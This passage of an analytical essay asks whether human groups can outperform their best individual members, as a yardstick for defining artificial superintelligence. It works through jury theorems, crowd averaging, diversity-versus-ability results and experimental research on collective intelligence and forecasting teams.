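However, the looser sense weakens the comparison. If people can form groups that are more capable than any person, we can reasonably expect that human-level machines could form groups more capable than any one machine. But a group of machines that performed as well as an equally large and well-run group of people would only match the DeepMind standard. To exceed it, the machines would need some advantage that people lack, such as being easy to copy. Genewein and colleagues think machines have such advantages, and their case depends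 more on these than on the comparison with organisations.

### Measuring against a group that has never existed

Genewein and colleagues admit that their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks". If an expert costs $150,000 a year, the 200,000 person-years of human work needed for the comparison on one problem would cost $30 billion. The work would take ten years, and the experts would have to do it without anything they had learnt since 2010.

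*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a comparison that somebody could actually carry out. It sets the machine and teams of experts the same tasks under the same conditions, and sorts the tasks into families. For each family it calculates

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average scores of the machine and the experts, $n$ is the number of tasks, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores from one task to another. The machine passes if $m$ reaches a chosen level, such as 2. To count as superintelligent, it must pass in every family and also show that it keeps improving itself.

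If there are 25 tasks, the machine averages 84 points, the experts average 80, and $s$ is 8, then $m$ is 2.5 and the machine passes. But with 2,500 tasks, the machine would get the same $m$ by averaging only 80.4. Passing therefore shows that the machine's lead is probably not due to chance, but the lead could be tiny, whereas an ASI is supposed to be far ahead.

History could provide a cheaper comparison, since we already know how people did on past problems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether an AI could discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. To compare a machine with a group, we could give it only what was known in 2010 and a problem that a whole field spent the next ten years on. It would be hard, though, to ensure that the machine's training data contained none of the later answers.

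Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty because there is no answer to leak. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI used AI to construct a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof concerns whether solutions can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. A proof like this can show that a machine has done something mathematicians had not. But nobody knows what 20,000 mathematicians would have found if they had worked on nothing else for ten years, because nobody has organised such a group.

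All these tests can show that a machine is not an ASI much more easily than they can show that it is one. The ideal group would do at least as well as any real one, so a machine that loses to a real team at some task falls short of the standard there, but a machine that wins might still have lost to the ideal group.

We could also stop comparing machines with people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human performance is not a natural reference point, and proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns to do important new tasks. This avoids having to imagine experts to compare the system with. But a hospital deciding whether to replace its staff with a machine would still have to compare how well each treated patients.

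## When a group can beat its best member

The four main ways a group can get better answers than its members are voting, averaging estimates, searching separately for a solution, and dividing up the knowledge a task needs. Each works only under certain conditions, and simple calculations show whether the group would beat its best member or only its average one.

### Voting

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published what we now call the jury theorem. A group has to choose between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. Each member is right with the same probability $p$, which is more than a half, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. For an odd number of members $n$, the majority is then right with probability

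$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which rises with $n$ and approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. An expert who is right 90% of the time would beat the group of 11 and lose to the group of 101. The group overtakes her at about forty members.

A group needs far more members to reach the same accuracy when each member is less reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority first exceeds 80% accuracy with 17 members if each is right 60% of the time, with 71 members at 55%, and with 1,771 at 51%. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less accurate. At 40%, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

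The 98% is also an average over close votes and landslides. Once we know the result, the chance that the majority is right depends only on its margin $d$, and equals

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

If our 101 voters split 51 to 50, the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than any single voter. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6.

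In Condorcet's theorem all members are equally good, so beating the best member is no harder than beating the average one. Suppose instead that the expert joins ten people who are each right 60% of the time. If everyone has one vote, the group is right about 81% of the time and would do better to let her decide alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls unequal competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable.

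The group can give better members more votes. For independent voters, the best weight is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the voter's probability of being right, which makes the expert's vote worth about 5.4 of the others'. The other ten then overrule her only if at least eight of them vote against her, and the group is right 90.6% of the time, slightly more often than the expert alone. But somebody has to know how good each voter is. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that the weights need not match competence perfectly but must be correlated with it.

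### Mistakes that members share

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make them independent, because they have usually seen the same evidence. If a witness lies convincingly, most jurors will believe him.

Suppose the evidence is sound in three trials out of four, and each juror is right 70% of the time in those trials. In the rest, the evidence is misleading and each juror is right only 30% of the time. Each juror is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority of 101 jurors is now right in nearly all the trials with sound evidence and almost none of those with misleading evidence, or about 75% of the time. That is no better than a majority of 11 independent jurors, and adding more jurors would not help. An expert who saw through most of the misleading evidence, and so was right 90% of the time, would beat a jury of any size.

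The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the jury theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, that allows for this. In their version, the quality of the evidence limits how accurate a very large group can be. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

### Averaging

Averaging has the same weakness. If people's estimates have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors are uncorrelated, the average of $n$ estimates has variance $\sigma^2/n$, as Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, set out in their comparison of groups and individuals. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance is

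$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

As the group grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the first. At a correlation of 0.2, the variance can never fall below $0.2\sigma^2$, which is the variance of the average of five independent guesses. If people guess how long some building work will take, and a typical guess is wrong by ten weeks, the average of a hundred independent guesses would typically be wrong by one week. At a correlation of 0.2, that average would typically be wrong by about 4.6 weeks, and the average of an unlimited crowd by 4.5. A builder whose own guesses are typically wrong by four weeks would therefore be more accurate than the crowd's average, however large the crowd.

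We can rearrange the formula to find how many independent people a group is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this to a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The panel was worth 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas with independent judges this would be expected less than once. For votes, however, the figure is only a guide. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), groups with the same correlation between each pair of voters can have very different majority accuracies, depending on how the voters influence one another or share information.

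Even without any assumption about independence, there is an exact relation between the error of a crowd and the errors of its members. If the true value is $\theta$, the guesses are $x_i$ and their average is $\bar{x}$, then

$$(\bar{x} - \theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their guesses, which is how widely the guesses spread around their own average. Diversity can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never greater than the members' average.

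Beating the average member is much weaker than beating the best member. Suppose that the building work takes 20 weeks and three people guess 15, 20 and 28. Their average is 21, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The members' average squared error is 29.7, and their diversity, the average squared distance of their guesses from 21, is 28.7. The crowd did far better than its typical member but worse than the person who guessed 20, who was exactly right.

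Diversity is not good in itself either. If the third person had guessed 40 weeks instead of 28, the diversity would have been about four times as great, but the crowd's guess would have been worse, at 25 weeks. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, stresses that ability and diversity play unequal parts in the identity. If every guess is perfect, the crowd is perfect without any diversity, but very diverse guesses can have an average far from the truth.

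Averaging regularly beats the best member only when the members are fairly similar in accuracy. If two people make independent errors, their plain average beats the better person's estimate only when the other's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. As with votes, the group can give better members more weight, but it then relies more and more on its best member.

### Searching for a solution

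Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the combination of a lock. A group then needs only one member to succeed. If each of $n$ members has an independent chance $p$ of finding the solution, the group's chance is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Chance for one member | 10 members | 1,000 members | 1,000,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
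| 1 in 100 | 10% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike voting, this never makes the group worse than its best member, since poor solvers can't outvote a good one. But it hardly helps when $p$ is nearly zero. A thousand people who each have a one in a million chance will almost certainly fail, and if the problem is beyond all of them, their number makes no difference. In a 1932 experiment by Shaw that AI Impacts describes, for example, nobody solved the last two problems.

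The group must also recognise the solution. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1% chance of finding the right answer and otherwise offer a wrong one. The group's test passes every right answer, but also 5% of wrong ones. On average, one right answer and about five wrong ones will pass, so the group probably has the right answer but doesn't know which one it is. *The more the merrier?* similarly finds that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems when it is hard to show that a solution is correct.

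Groups can do much better if they can check part of a solution. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and each member has a one in ten chance of getting each step right. One person's chance of completing all ten is one in ten billion. If fifty people each work alone, the chance that at least one of them completes all ten is one in 200 million. But if all fifty try the first step, adopt the first success and then move on to the next step together, their chance of completing all ten is about 95%.

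Building on other people's work is not always better, though. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) compared people who worked separately with chains of people who each continued from the last person's solution. The better method depended on the members' skill and the complexity of the problem.

The fifty people may also have no advantage except speed. If someone who fails at a step has the same one in ten chance on every new try, one person with fifty times as long would do just as well. A group offers more than extra time only if its members get stuck at different steps.

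### Hong and Page's argument for diversity

Lu Hong and Scott Page made this idea famous in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which found that a randomly chosen team could do better than a team of the best individual performers. According to a University of Michigan announcement of the work, they used "diversity" mainly to mean differences in how people represent and tackle problems, rather than race or gender.

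Their main evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). In the 2019 version, solvers look for a high point among 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Each solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 3, 7 and 12 looks three points ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then tries seven points ahead, then twelve, and continues until none of the three helps. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can go higher.

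Across 1,000 landscapes, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best. The random team won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers on a given landscape tend to be alike, so they get stuck in the same places. On one landscape, all nine of the best solvers used both 4 and 12.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. A small example adapted from Romaniega illustrates it. Three engineers try to improve a design whose quality can be 25, 50, 75 or 100. The table shows the quality at which each engineer leaves the design.

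| Starting quality | Ana | Ben | Cara | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 75 | 69 | 69 | 100 |

Ana is the best engineer, but she can't improve a design of quality 50. Ben can, and Ana can then finish the job. In *Making the Difference*, Page calls this benefit of combining people's tools superadditivity. A group without Ana can outperform her on average quality, contrary to Romaniega's claim. Ben and Cara together average 81, although they never get from a worse design to the best one.

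The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better, and no two solutions are equally good;
- no solver ever makes a solution worse, and a second attempt by the same solver adds nothing;
- one solver is the best on average, but even that solver sometimes fails;
- whenever a solution is not the best possible, at least one solver in the pool can improve it;
- there are unlimited copies of every solver.

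The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that these assumptions leave almost nothing to prove. Suppose we choose fifty solvers from a pool of six by rolling a die fifty times. The fifty will almost certainly include all six, and between them the six can always find the best solution. If we instead roll the die 10,000 times and keep the best fifty results, we will almost certainly get fifty copies of the best solver, which do no better than one copy. So the theorem in effect compares the whole pool with one of its members. A company can't choose fifty employees from six applicants, so the theorem has no bearing on whom it should hire. People also don't behave like copies of an algorithm. Thompson gives the example of painting a house, where ten people would probably share out the walls instead of all painting the same one, as ten copies of a program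 would.

She also pointed out that the theorem was false as published because Hong and Page had left out the assumption that no two solutions are equally good, though this was easy to fix. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* replies that her mathematical criticisms are "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant to the validity of the theorem". That doesn't answer her main complaint, because a valid theorem can still tell us very little. Romaniega adds that, under the same assumptions, a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the best solution, which few committees do.

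Thompson's criticism of the simulation is less successful. She argued that randomness, not diversity, explained the random teams' success, because teams with the greatest possible diversity did worse than a typical random team. But she used Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, which treats the step lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though they contain the same numbers. Grim and colleagues instead built teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these clearly beat the random teams. This result supports the original explanation, which Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, defends in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019).

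Another problem, which Grim and colleagues found, is that the heights are random, so a solver who does well on one landscape is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. The "best" solvers were therefore lucky rather than expert. When Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights, some solvers did consistently well. The team of the best solvers then narrowly beat the random team on most landscapes. Giving the solvers a wider range of step lengths restored the random team's advantage.

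So the simulation shows that diversity can beat ability, but not how often it does. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reaches much the same conclusion after replicating Hong and Page's models. Whether diversity beats ability probably depends on the task. Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a relay race, for which a coach should choose the fastest runners. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that, in earlier research, diversity mattered more than ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

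### Specialisation

Ana, Ben and Cara all work on the same design in turn. Specialists can instead work on different parts of it. Suppose ten engineers need to estimate the weight of a satellite with ten parts. Each knows the weight of one part to within about 1 kg and can guess the others only to within about 10 kg. If all the errors are independent, an engineer who estimates the total alone will typically be wrong by 30 kg, and the average of all ten totals by 9.5 kg. If each engineer estimates only the part she knows and somebody adds up the results, the error is typically only about 3 kg.

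Averaging helps because the engineers' errors partly cancel, but it gives the engineer who knows a part no more weight than each of the nine who are guessing. Dividing the work uses only the best knowledge of each part. Pilgrim and colleagues make a related distinction between combining independent information about the same thing and combining information about different things.

Specialisation lets a group know more than any one person has time to learn, as in the making of a pencil. The group can also keep its knowledge after its members die, if they teach their successors.

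To benefit from this, a group has to find out who knows what and make the parts fit together. If each of a hundred parts has a 99% chance of working and all of them are necessary, the whole has only a 37% chance of working, so the group must test the parts and repair the faulty ones. Its members must also tell one another about changes that affect their work. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so in most large groups, not everyone can talk to everyone else. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that some tasks are hard to divide. A chimpanzee cracking a nut has to control both the nut and the stone precisely, and a second chimpanzee would get in the way.

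### Which gains could go beyond every individual?

Voting and averaging combine people's existing judgements into a more reliable one. The result can beat every individual on a particular question, as the 101 independent voters beat the expert. But someone still has to pose the question and supply the possible answers, and if the evidence misleads everyone, adding more people won't correct the error. When one member is much better than the rest, a group that weights its members' judgements well mostly follows that member, so it does only slightly better than she would alone.

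A group whose members search for a solution separately can do much better than its best member if many of them each have a reasonable chance of success. Searching separately helps little with problems that even the most able people have almost no chance of solving, and these matter most to a claim of superintelligence. A group can solve such a problem if it can divide the work into steps that some of its members can take, and can tell when each step is right.

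Specialisation is the most plausible way for groups to outperform every individual in many fields, because no one could learn everything the group knows. It works particularly well in engineering, medicine and much of science, where people can often divide a problem into parts and test the results. Where they can do neither, as in much of strategy, a group's best option may be to find its most able member and take her advice.

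## Experiments comparing groups with individuals

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century, mostly by giving students or volunteers short tasks with known answers. The results depend heavily on which individuals they use. For a group of four, the best of four people working separately is a fairer comparison than a typical person. Psychologists call the four people working separately a nominal group. If the experimenter assigns people at random, the best person in a nominal group is on average as able as the best member of a real group of the same size. Real groups that do better than nominal ones therefore meet the best-member standard, at least on average.

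### Puzzles with right answers

In 1932 Marjorie Shaw timed individuals and groups of four on spatial, logical and verbal problems. According to AI Impacts' summary, the groups did much better on problems that anyone could solve at all, mostly because they succeeded far more often. This shows that the groups beat the average individual, but not that they beat their own best members. If one person in seven can solve a puzzle alone, a group of four has a 46% chance of including at least one solver, so it could succeed that often even if only one member contributed. The statisticians Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon made this kind of objection to Shaw's results in 1955.

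Shaw recorded the groups' discussions. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them. AI Impacts thinks this kind of error correction could be an important part of the advantage of groups. The evidence is limited, though, because rejecting wrong suggestions did not lead these groups to a solution.

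In 1952, Donald Taylor and William Faust tested individuals, pairs and groups of four on twenty questions. The groups beat the individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Extra players have little to do in this game, because a yes-or-no question can at best halve the remaining possibilities, and nobody can choose the next question sensibly before hearing the last answer. A third or fourth player helps only by thinking of a better question than the first two did. If a group of four takes as long as a pair, it also uses twice as much of its members' time.

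AI Impacts lists several other early experiments. Gurnee (1936) found that groups learned mazes faster than individuals and with fewer false moves. Thorndike (1938) found that groups were better than individuals at completing limericks and solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. This may be because anyone can suggest a word for a crossword and the others can check that it fits, whereas a person making one has to keep the whole grid in mind. These experiments also compared groups with individuals in general, so they don't show whether the groups did better than their best members.

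Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) used a stricter comparison in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*. They gave 760 students a code in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn, the solver asked for the sum of some letters, such as A + D, and got the answer in letters. The solver then proposed a hypothesis about the code and learned whether it was right. Some sums are much more informative than others. For example, the ten digits add up to 45, so a solver who asks for the sum of all ten letters learns which letters stand for 4 and 5.

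Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of individuals and proposed more complex sums. Groups of five did no better than groups of three, and pairs only equalled the better of two individuals. This is good evidence that small groups can meet the best-member standard, and that they do it by thinking of better moves rather than relying on their cleverest member.

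The problem also suits groups unusually well because members can prove good ideas to each other, which is much harder to do with corporate strategy. Once somebody explains why the ten letters must add up to 45, everyone can see that it is true, so a good idea from even the quietest member has a fair chance of being adopted.

### When a task becomes more complex

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues varied only the difficulty of a single task. Participants had to assign students to rooms in a hall of residence. Each student was worth more points in some rooms than in others, and rules limited who could live near whom. The researchers made the task more complex by adding students, rooms and rules. They first tested 1,200 people individually, then assigned them at random to work alone or in groups of three.

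On the complex versions, the groups were as fast as the fastest of three individuals and more efficient than the most efficient of them, where efficiency is the quality of the solution relative to the time it took. The groups lost this advantage on the simple versions, probably because they spent much of their time agreeing on an easy answer. They also tried more solutions, and more varied ones, than people working alone.

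However, the best individuals found better solutions than the groups did. Whether the groups met the best-member standard therefore depends on whether performance is measured by quality or efficiency. Suppose a group scores 90 points in five minutes and the best individual scores 95 in nine. The group earns 18 points a minute and the individual fewer than 11, but the individual has the better room plan. For a claim of superintelligence, quality seems more important than efficiency, because finding good solutions quickly doesn't show that a group can find solutions that individuals can't.

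### Breaking an estimate into parts

In a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, Federico Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues studied how groups reach an estimate. According to ScienceAlert, they recruited 900 people for three experiments on questions such as how many steps a monument has. Few people know such a number, but they can work it out roughly. If a tower is about 60 metres high and each step is about 20 centimetres high, it has about 300 steps. This is called the Fermi method, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

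In one experiment, groups of four discussed the questions in chatrooms without any instructions. The groups that broke a question into parts were more accurate than those that mainly exchanged guesses, and no single clever member had dominated the discussion. More capable groups might simply have been more likely to think of this method, so in another experiment the researchers told some groups to average their guesses and others to break the question into parts. The groups that broke it into parts did better, which suggests that the method itself helps.

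Finally, the researchers told everyone to use the method, half of them alone and half in groups. The groups were more accurate, and the researchers think sharing and checking one another's estimates helped. That is plausible, since one person can point out that another has forgotten the spire. But the average of four people's separate estimates would usually be more accurate than one person's estimate. This result therefore shows only that the groups meet the average-member standard. The value of discussion depends on how much more accurate the groups are than the average of four estimates made separately with the method.

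The results suggest that people can learn to make a group more accurate, as Engelbart hoped. But they cover only numerical estimates, and the researchers say it is not yet known whether the method helps with other decisions.

### A general factor of group ability

Each of these experiments used one kind of task, but superintelligence requires breadth. A group that is very good at breaking codes may be bad at negotiating. As with the conversational swarms that took an IQ test, we need to know whether groups that do well at one task tend to do well at others, or whether they have only a collection of separate skills.

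In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave groups something like an IQ test, in two studies with 699 people in total. In the first, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources, then played draughts against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a wider range of tasks, then designed a building under strict rules.

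The scores of the 40 groups on different tasks had a modest average correlation of 0.28. If we pick two groups at random, the one that did better on one task will also do better on another about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Woolley and colleagues then used factor analysis to find the single underlying score that explained as much of the variation across all the tasks as possible. This leading factor accounted for 43% of the variance, and the next for only 18%. They called the leading factor $c$, by analogy with $g$, the general factor in individual intelligence, which usually accounts for 30% to 50%.

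These percentages sound more impressive than the correlations behind them. With $k$ tasks and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, the leading factor must account for at least

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}{k}$$

of the variance. With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, that is already 42%. Even if the five tasks had nothing to do with one another, the leading factor would account for at least 20%. So the 43% adds very little to the finding that the tasks were moderately correlated.

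More surprisingly, $c$ was only weakly correlated with the members' intelligence. Across both studies, its correlation was 0.15 with their average intelligence and 0.19 with the cleverest member's. A group's score at draughts had a correlation of 0.52 with $c$, but only 0.18 with the members' average intelligence and 0.13 with the cleverest member's. Among people who did the design task alone, intelligence did predict success.

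Three other things predicted $c$ better. Groups scored higher if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes, if they shared the talking more equally, and if they included more women. Having more women seemed to help largely because women scored higher on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict $c$.

If Woolley and colleagues are right, we could make groups generally more intelligent without finding cleverer people, which would strongly support the view that people need only better organisation. They suggested that better electronic tools for collaboration might raise a group's intelligence, and that raising a group's intelligence might be much easier than raising an individual's.

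But $c$ measures a group only relative to other groups. The group with the highest $c$ in the experiment could still do worse on every task than its best member would have done alone. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review, therefore treats research on the $c$-factor and research on synergy as separate streams. To qualify as superintelligent, a group would need to perform at a high level across a wide range of tasks, but Woolley and colleagues tested only whether groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others.

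### Failed replications and reanalyses

Other researchers soon questioned whether $c$ exists and, if it does, whether it is anything more than the members' intelligence. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed fourteen studies with 1,359 groups. Woolley or her co-authors had taken part in most of them. Her team had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while all independent attempts had failed partly or completely.

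One of these failures came from Barlow and Dennis, who tested 86 online groups on three tasks and found hardly any relationship between groups' scores on the different tasks. The leading factor accounted for 42% of the variance, almost the same as in Woolley's study, but it would account for at least 33% even if the three tasks were unrelated. The tasks included brainstorming ideas for attracting tourists and choosing between applicants to a college. Rowe and colleagues doubt how well such tasks measure intelligence, so the result may reflect the tasks more than the groups.

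Bates and Gupta, by contrast, found a general factor in three studies in Britain and India. They argued that it was simply the members' own intelligence, which accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups in their data. If they are right, recruiting intelligent people is the way to form an intelligent group.

Credé and Howardson reanalysed six samples and concluded that a general factor could not explain much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks.

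Rowe and colleagues also combined the results and found an average correlation of 0.26 between $c$ and performance on a separate task, half the figure for draughts in the original study. All but one of the studies behind that average came from Woolley's team. The correlation between members' average intelligence and performance was only 0.06. This comparison appears to favour $c$, but it rests on five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had together put the correlation with average intelligence at 0.28. The correlation between $c$ and average intelligence also varied with who ran the studies. It was 0.32 in independent studies and 0.10 in those by Woolley's team.

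Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance. Rowe and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relationships they were testing. In Woolley's study of 40 groups, for example, the correlation between $c$ and the cleverest member's intelligence was 0.27, which was not statistically significant. With so few groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from just below zero to 0.54, so the result is very weak evidence that there is no relationship.

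Small samples are a problem for the critics too. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. One factor covered reasoning, memory and brainstorming, and the other covered vocabulary. But neither model fitted well by the usual standards, and 29 groups is a small sample for deciding between them. None of the three predictors of $c$ reached significance, though the correlation between the groups' scores and their members' scores on the eyes test was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.26 that Woolley and colleagues had reported as a positive finding.

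### The pooled analysis

Woolley's team responded with a much larger dataset. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, which predicted performance on other tasks. How members worked together was the best predictor of this factor, followed by individual skill and then group composition.

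The pooled analysis makes it much less likely that the original correlations were a fluke. The correlations averaged 0.27, and the leading factor accounted for 44% of the variance, both very close to the 2010 figures. But as Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out, the analysis used only the team's own studies, which relied on one online set of tests, and left out the published studies with conflicting results. Pooling makes an estimate more precise but cannot remove a bias that all the studies share. For example, if typing quickly and taking turns raise a group's score on these tests, they will do so in all 22 studies.

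The ranking of the predictors also softens the 2010 claim. Members' intelligence seemed hardly to matter then, but in the pooled analysis their skill is the second most important influence. This brings the two sides closer, since few people would deny that a group's performance depends on both its members' ability and how well they cooperate.

The two sides also found similar correlations between tasks, despite their different conclusions. The average correlation was 0.28 in the 2010 study, 0.27 in the pooled analysis and 0.26 in the small study that rejected a single factor. Of the 171 correlations that Rowe, Hattie and Hester counted across twelve sets of results, 163 were positive. Groups that do well at one short mental task therefore tend to do somewhat better at others. Researchers still disagree about whether one ability or several explain this, and how much of it comes from the individual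 members.

The range of tasks may matter more for superintelligence than either question. According to Rowe, Hattie and Munro, a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues found that a single factor applied only to well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles and numerical reasoning. Tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflicting interests required several factors. If this is right, we cannot infer from a group's skill at puzzles that it will be good at diplomacy, and much of the work institutions do is more like diplomacy than puzzles.

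### Teams of forecasters

Forecasting tournaments test groups on harder questions and for much longer. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as elections, wars and changes in oil prices. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, the most successful entrant. They scored forecasters by the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In the simplest version, someone who gives an event an 80% chance gets 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

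In the first year, the project randomly assigned some volunteers to teams, which were on average 23% more accurate than volunteers working alone, according to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). The project then put the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of about a dozen. Members of these teams became about 50% more accurate than the year before. This improvement is striking because people chosen for an exceptionally good year usually do worse in the next one, when they are less lucky.

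Tetlock and Gardner also compared teams with prediction markets. Ordinary teams beat the average of the crowd by about 10%, markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. These results do not show that discussion combines judgements better than trading does, because the superforecasters were much better forecasters than the traders to begin with, and the traders were not risking real money.

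In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues removed the difference in talent by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to polls in which they stated probabilities. The markets were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But the polls were more accurate than the markets when people discussed their forecasts in teams and the researchers combined the results statistically. The researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for general over- or underconfidence. Much of the polls' advantage came from the weighting by past accuracy.

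In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2022), Atanasov and colleagues compared prediction markets with team polls, using ordinary and elite forecasters in each. Small elite crowds beat larger ordinary ones in both systems, while the difference between markets and polls was too small to be reliable. For forecasting at least, choosing the right people seems to matter more than choosing how to combine their judgements. This is some evidence against the idea that organisation can make up for ordinary members, although discussion clearly helped as well.

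These results show that teams can beat typical forecasters and even good markets, but not that a team of superforecasters beats its best member. That comparison is hard to make because the member with the best record at the end of the year has usually been lucky as well as skilled. Tetlock and Gardner report that about 30% of superforecasters dropped out of the top group from one year to the next. A fair test would choose the best member in advance and compare that person's later forecasts with the team's, since an organisation that wanted to rely on its best forecaster would also have to choose in advance.

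### Groups that learn faster and become biased

Sharing information can also lead a group to agree on something false. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, asked 2,000 people to act as hiring managers in sets of ten. In each of 50 rounds, every manager hired a worker from one of ten groups, which differed only in colour, then learned whether the worker had succeeded and earned a bonus if so. In some sets managers saw only their own results, while in others they also saw each other's.

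Managers who shared their results earned 17% more when one colour was the best, because they found it sooner. When all ten colours were equally good, sharing brought no extra money, but the managers still came to favour a few colours. In more than 78% of the sets that shared results, a single colour received over half the hires in the last round. Gao and Bai measured how evenly the managers spread their hires by entropy, which is highest when every colour gets an equal share. Sharing reduced entropy by 48.5%, roughly the difference between spreading hires evenly over eight or nine colours and over three.

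This can happen even if no manager is prejudiced or foolish. Suppose the first two red workers succeed and the first blue one fails. If all ten managers see these results, they all have some reason to choose red. Because workers of every colour are fairly good, most of the red workers then succeed, and the managers have little reason to try blue again. When managers learn separately, one may give up on blue while another has good luck with it, so their mistakes roughly cancel out. Gao and Bai also simulated managers who learned according to the rules of probability, and these managers developed the same bias to a smaller degree. A later version of the work, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds an experiment with hiring professionals and reports the same pattern.

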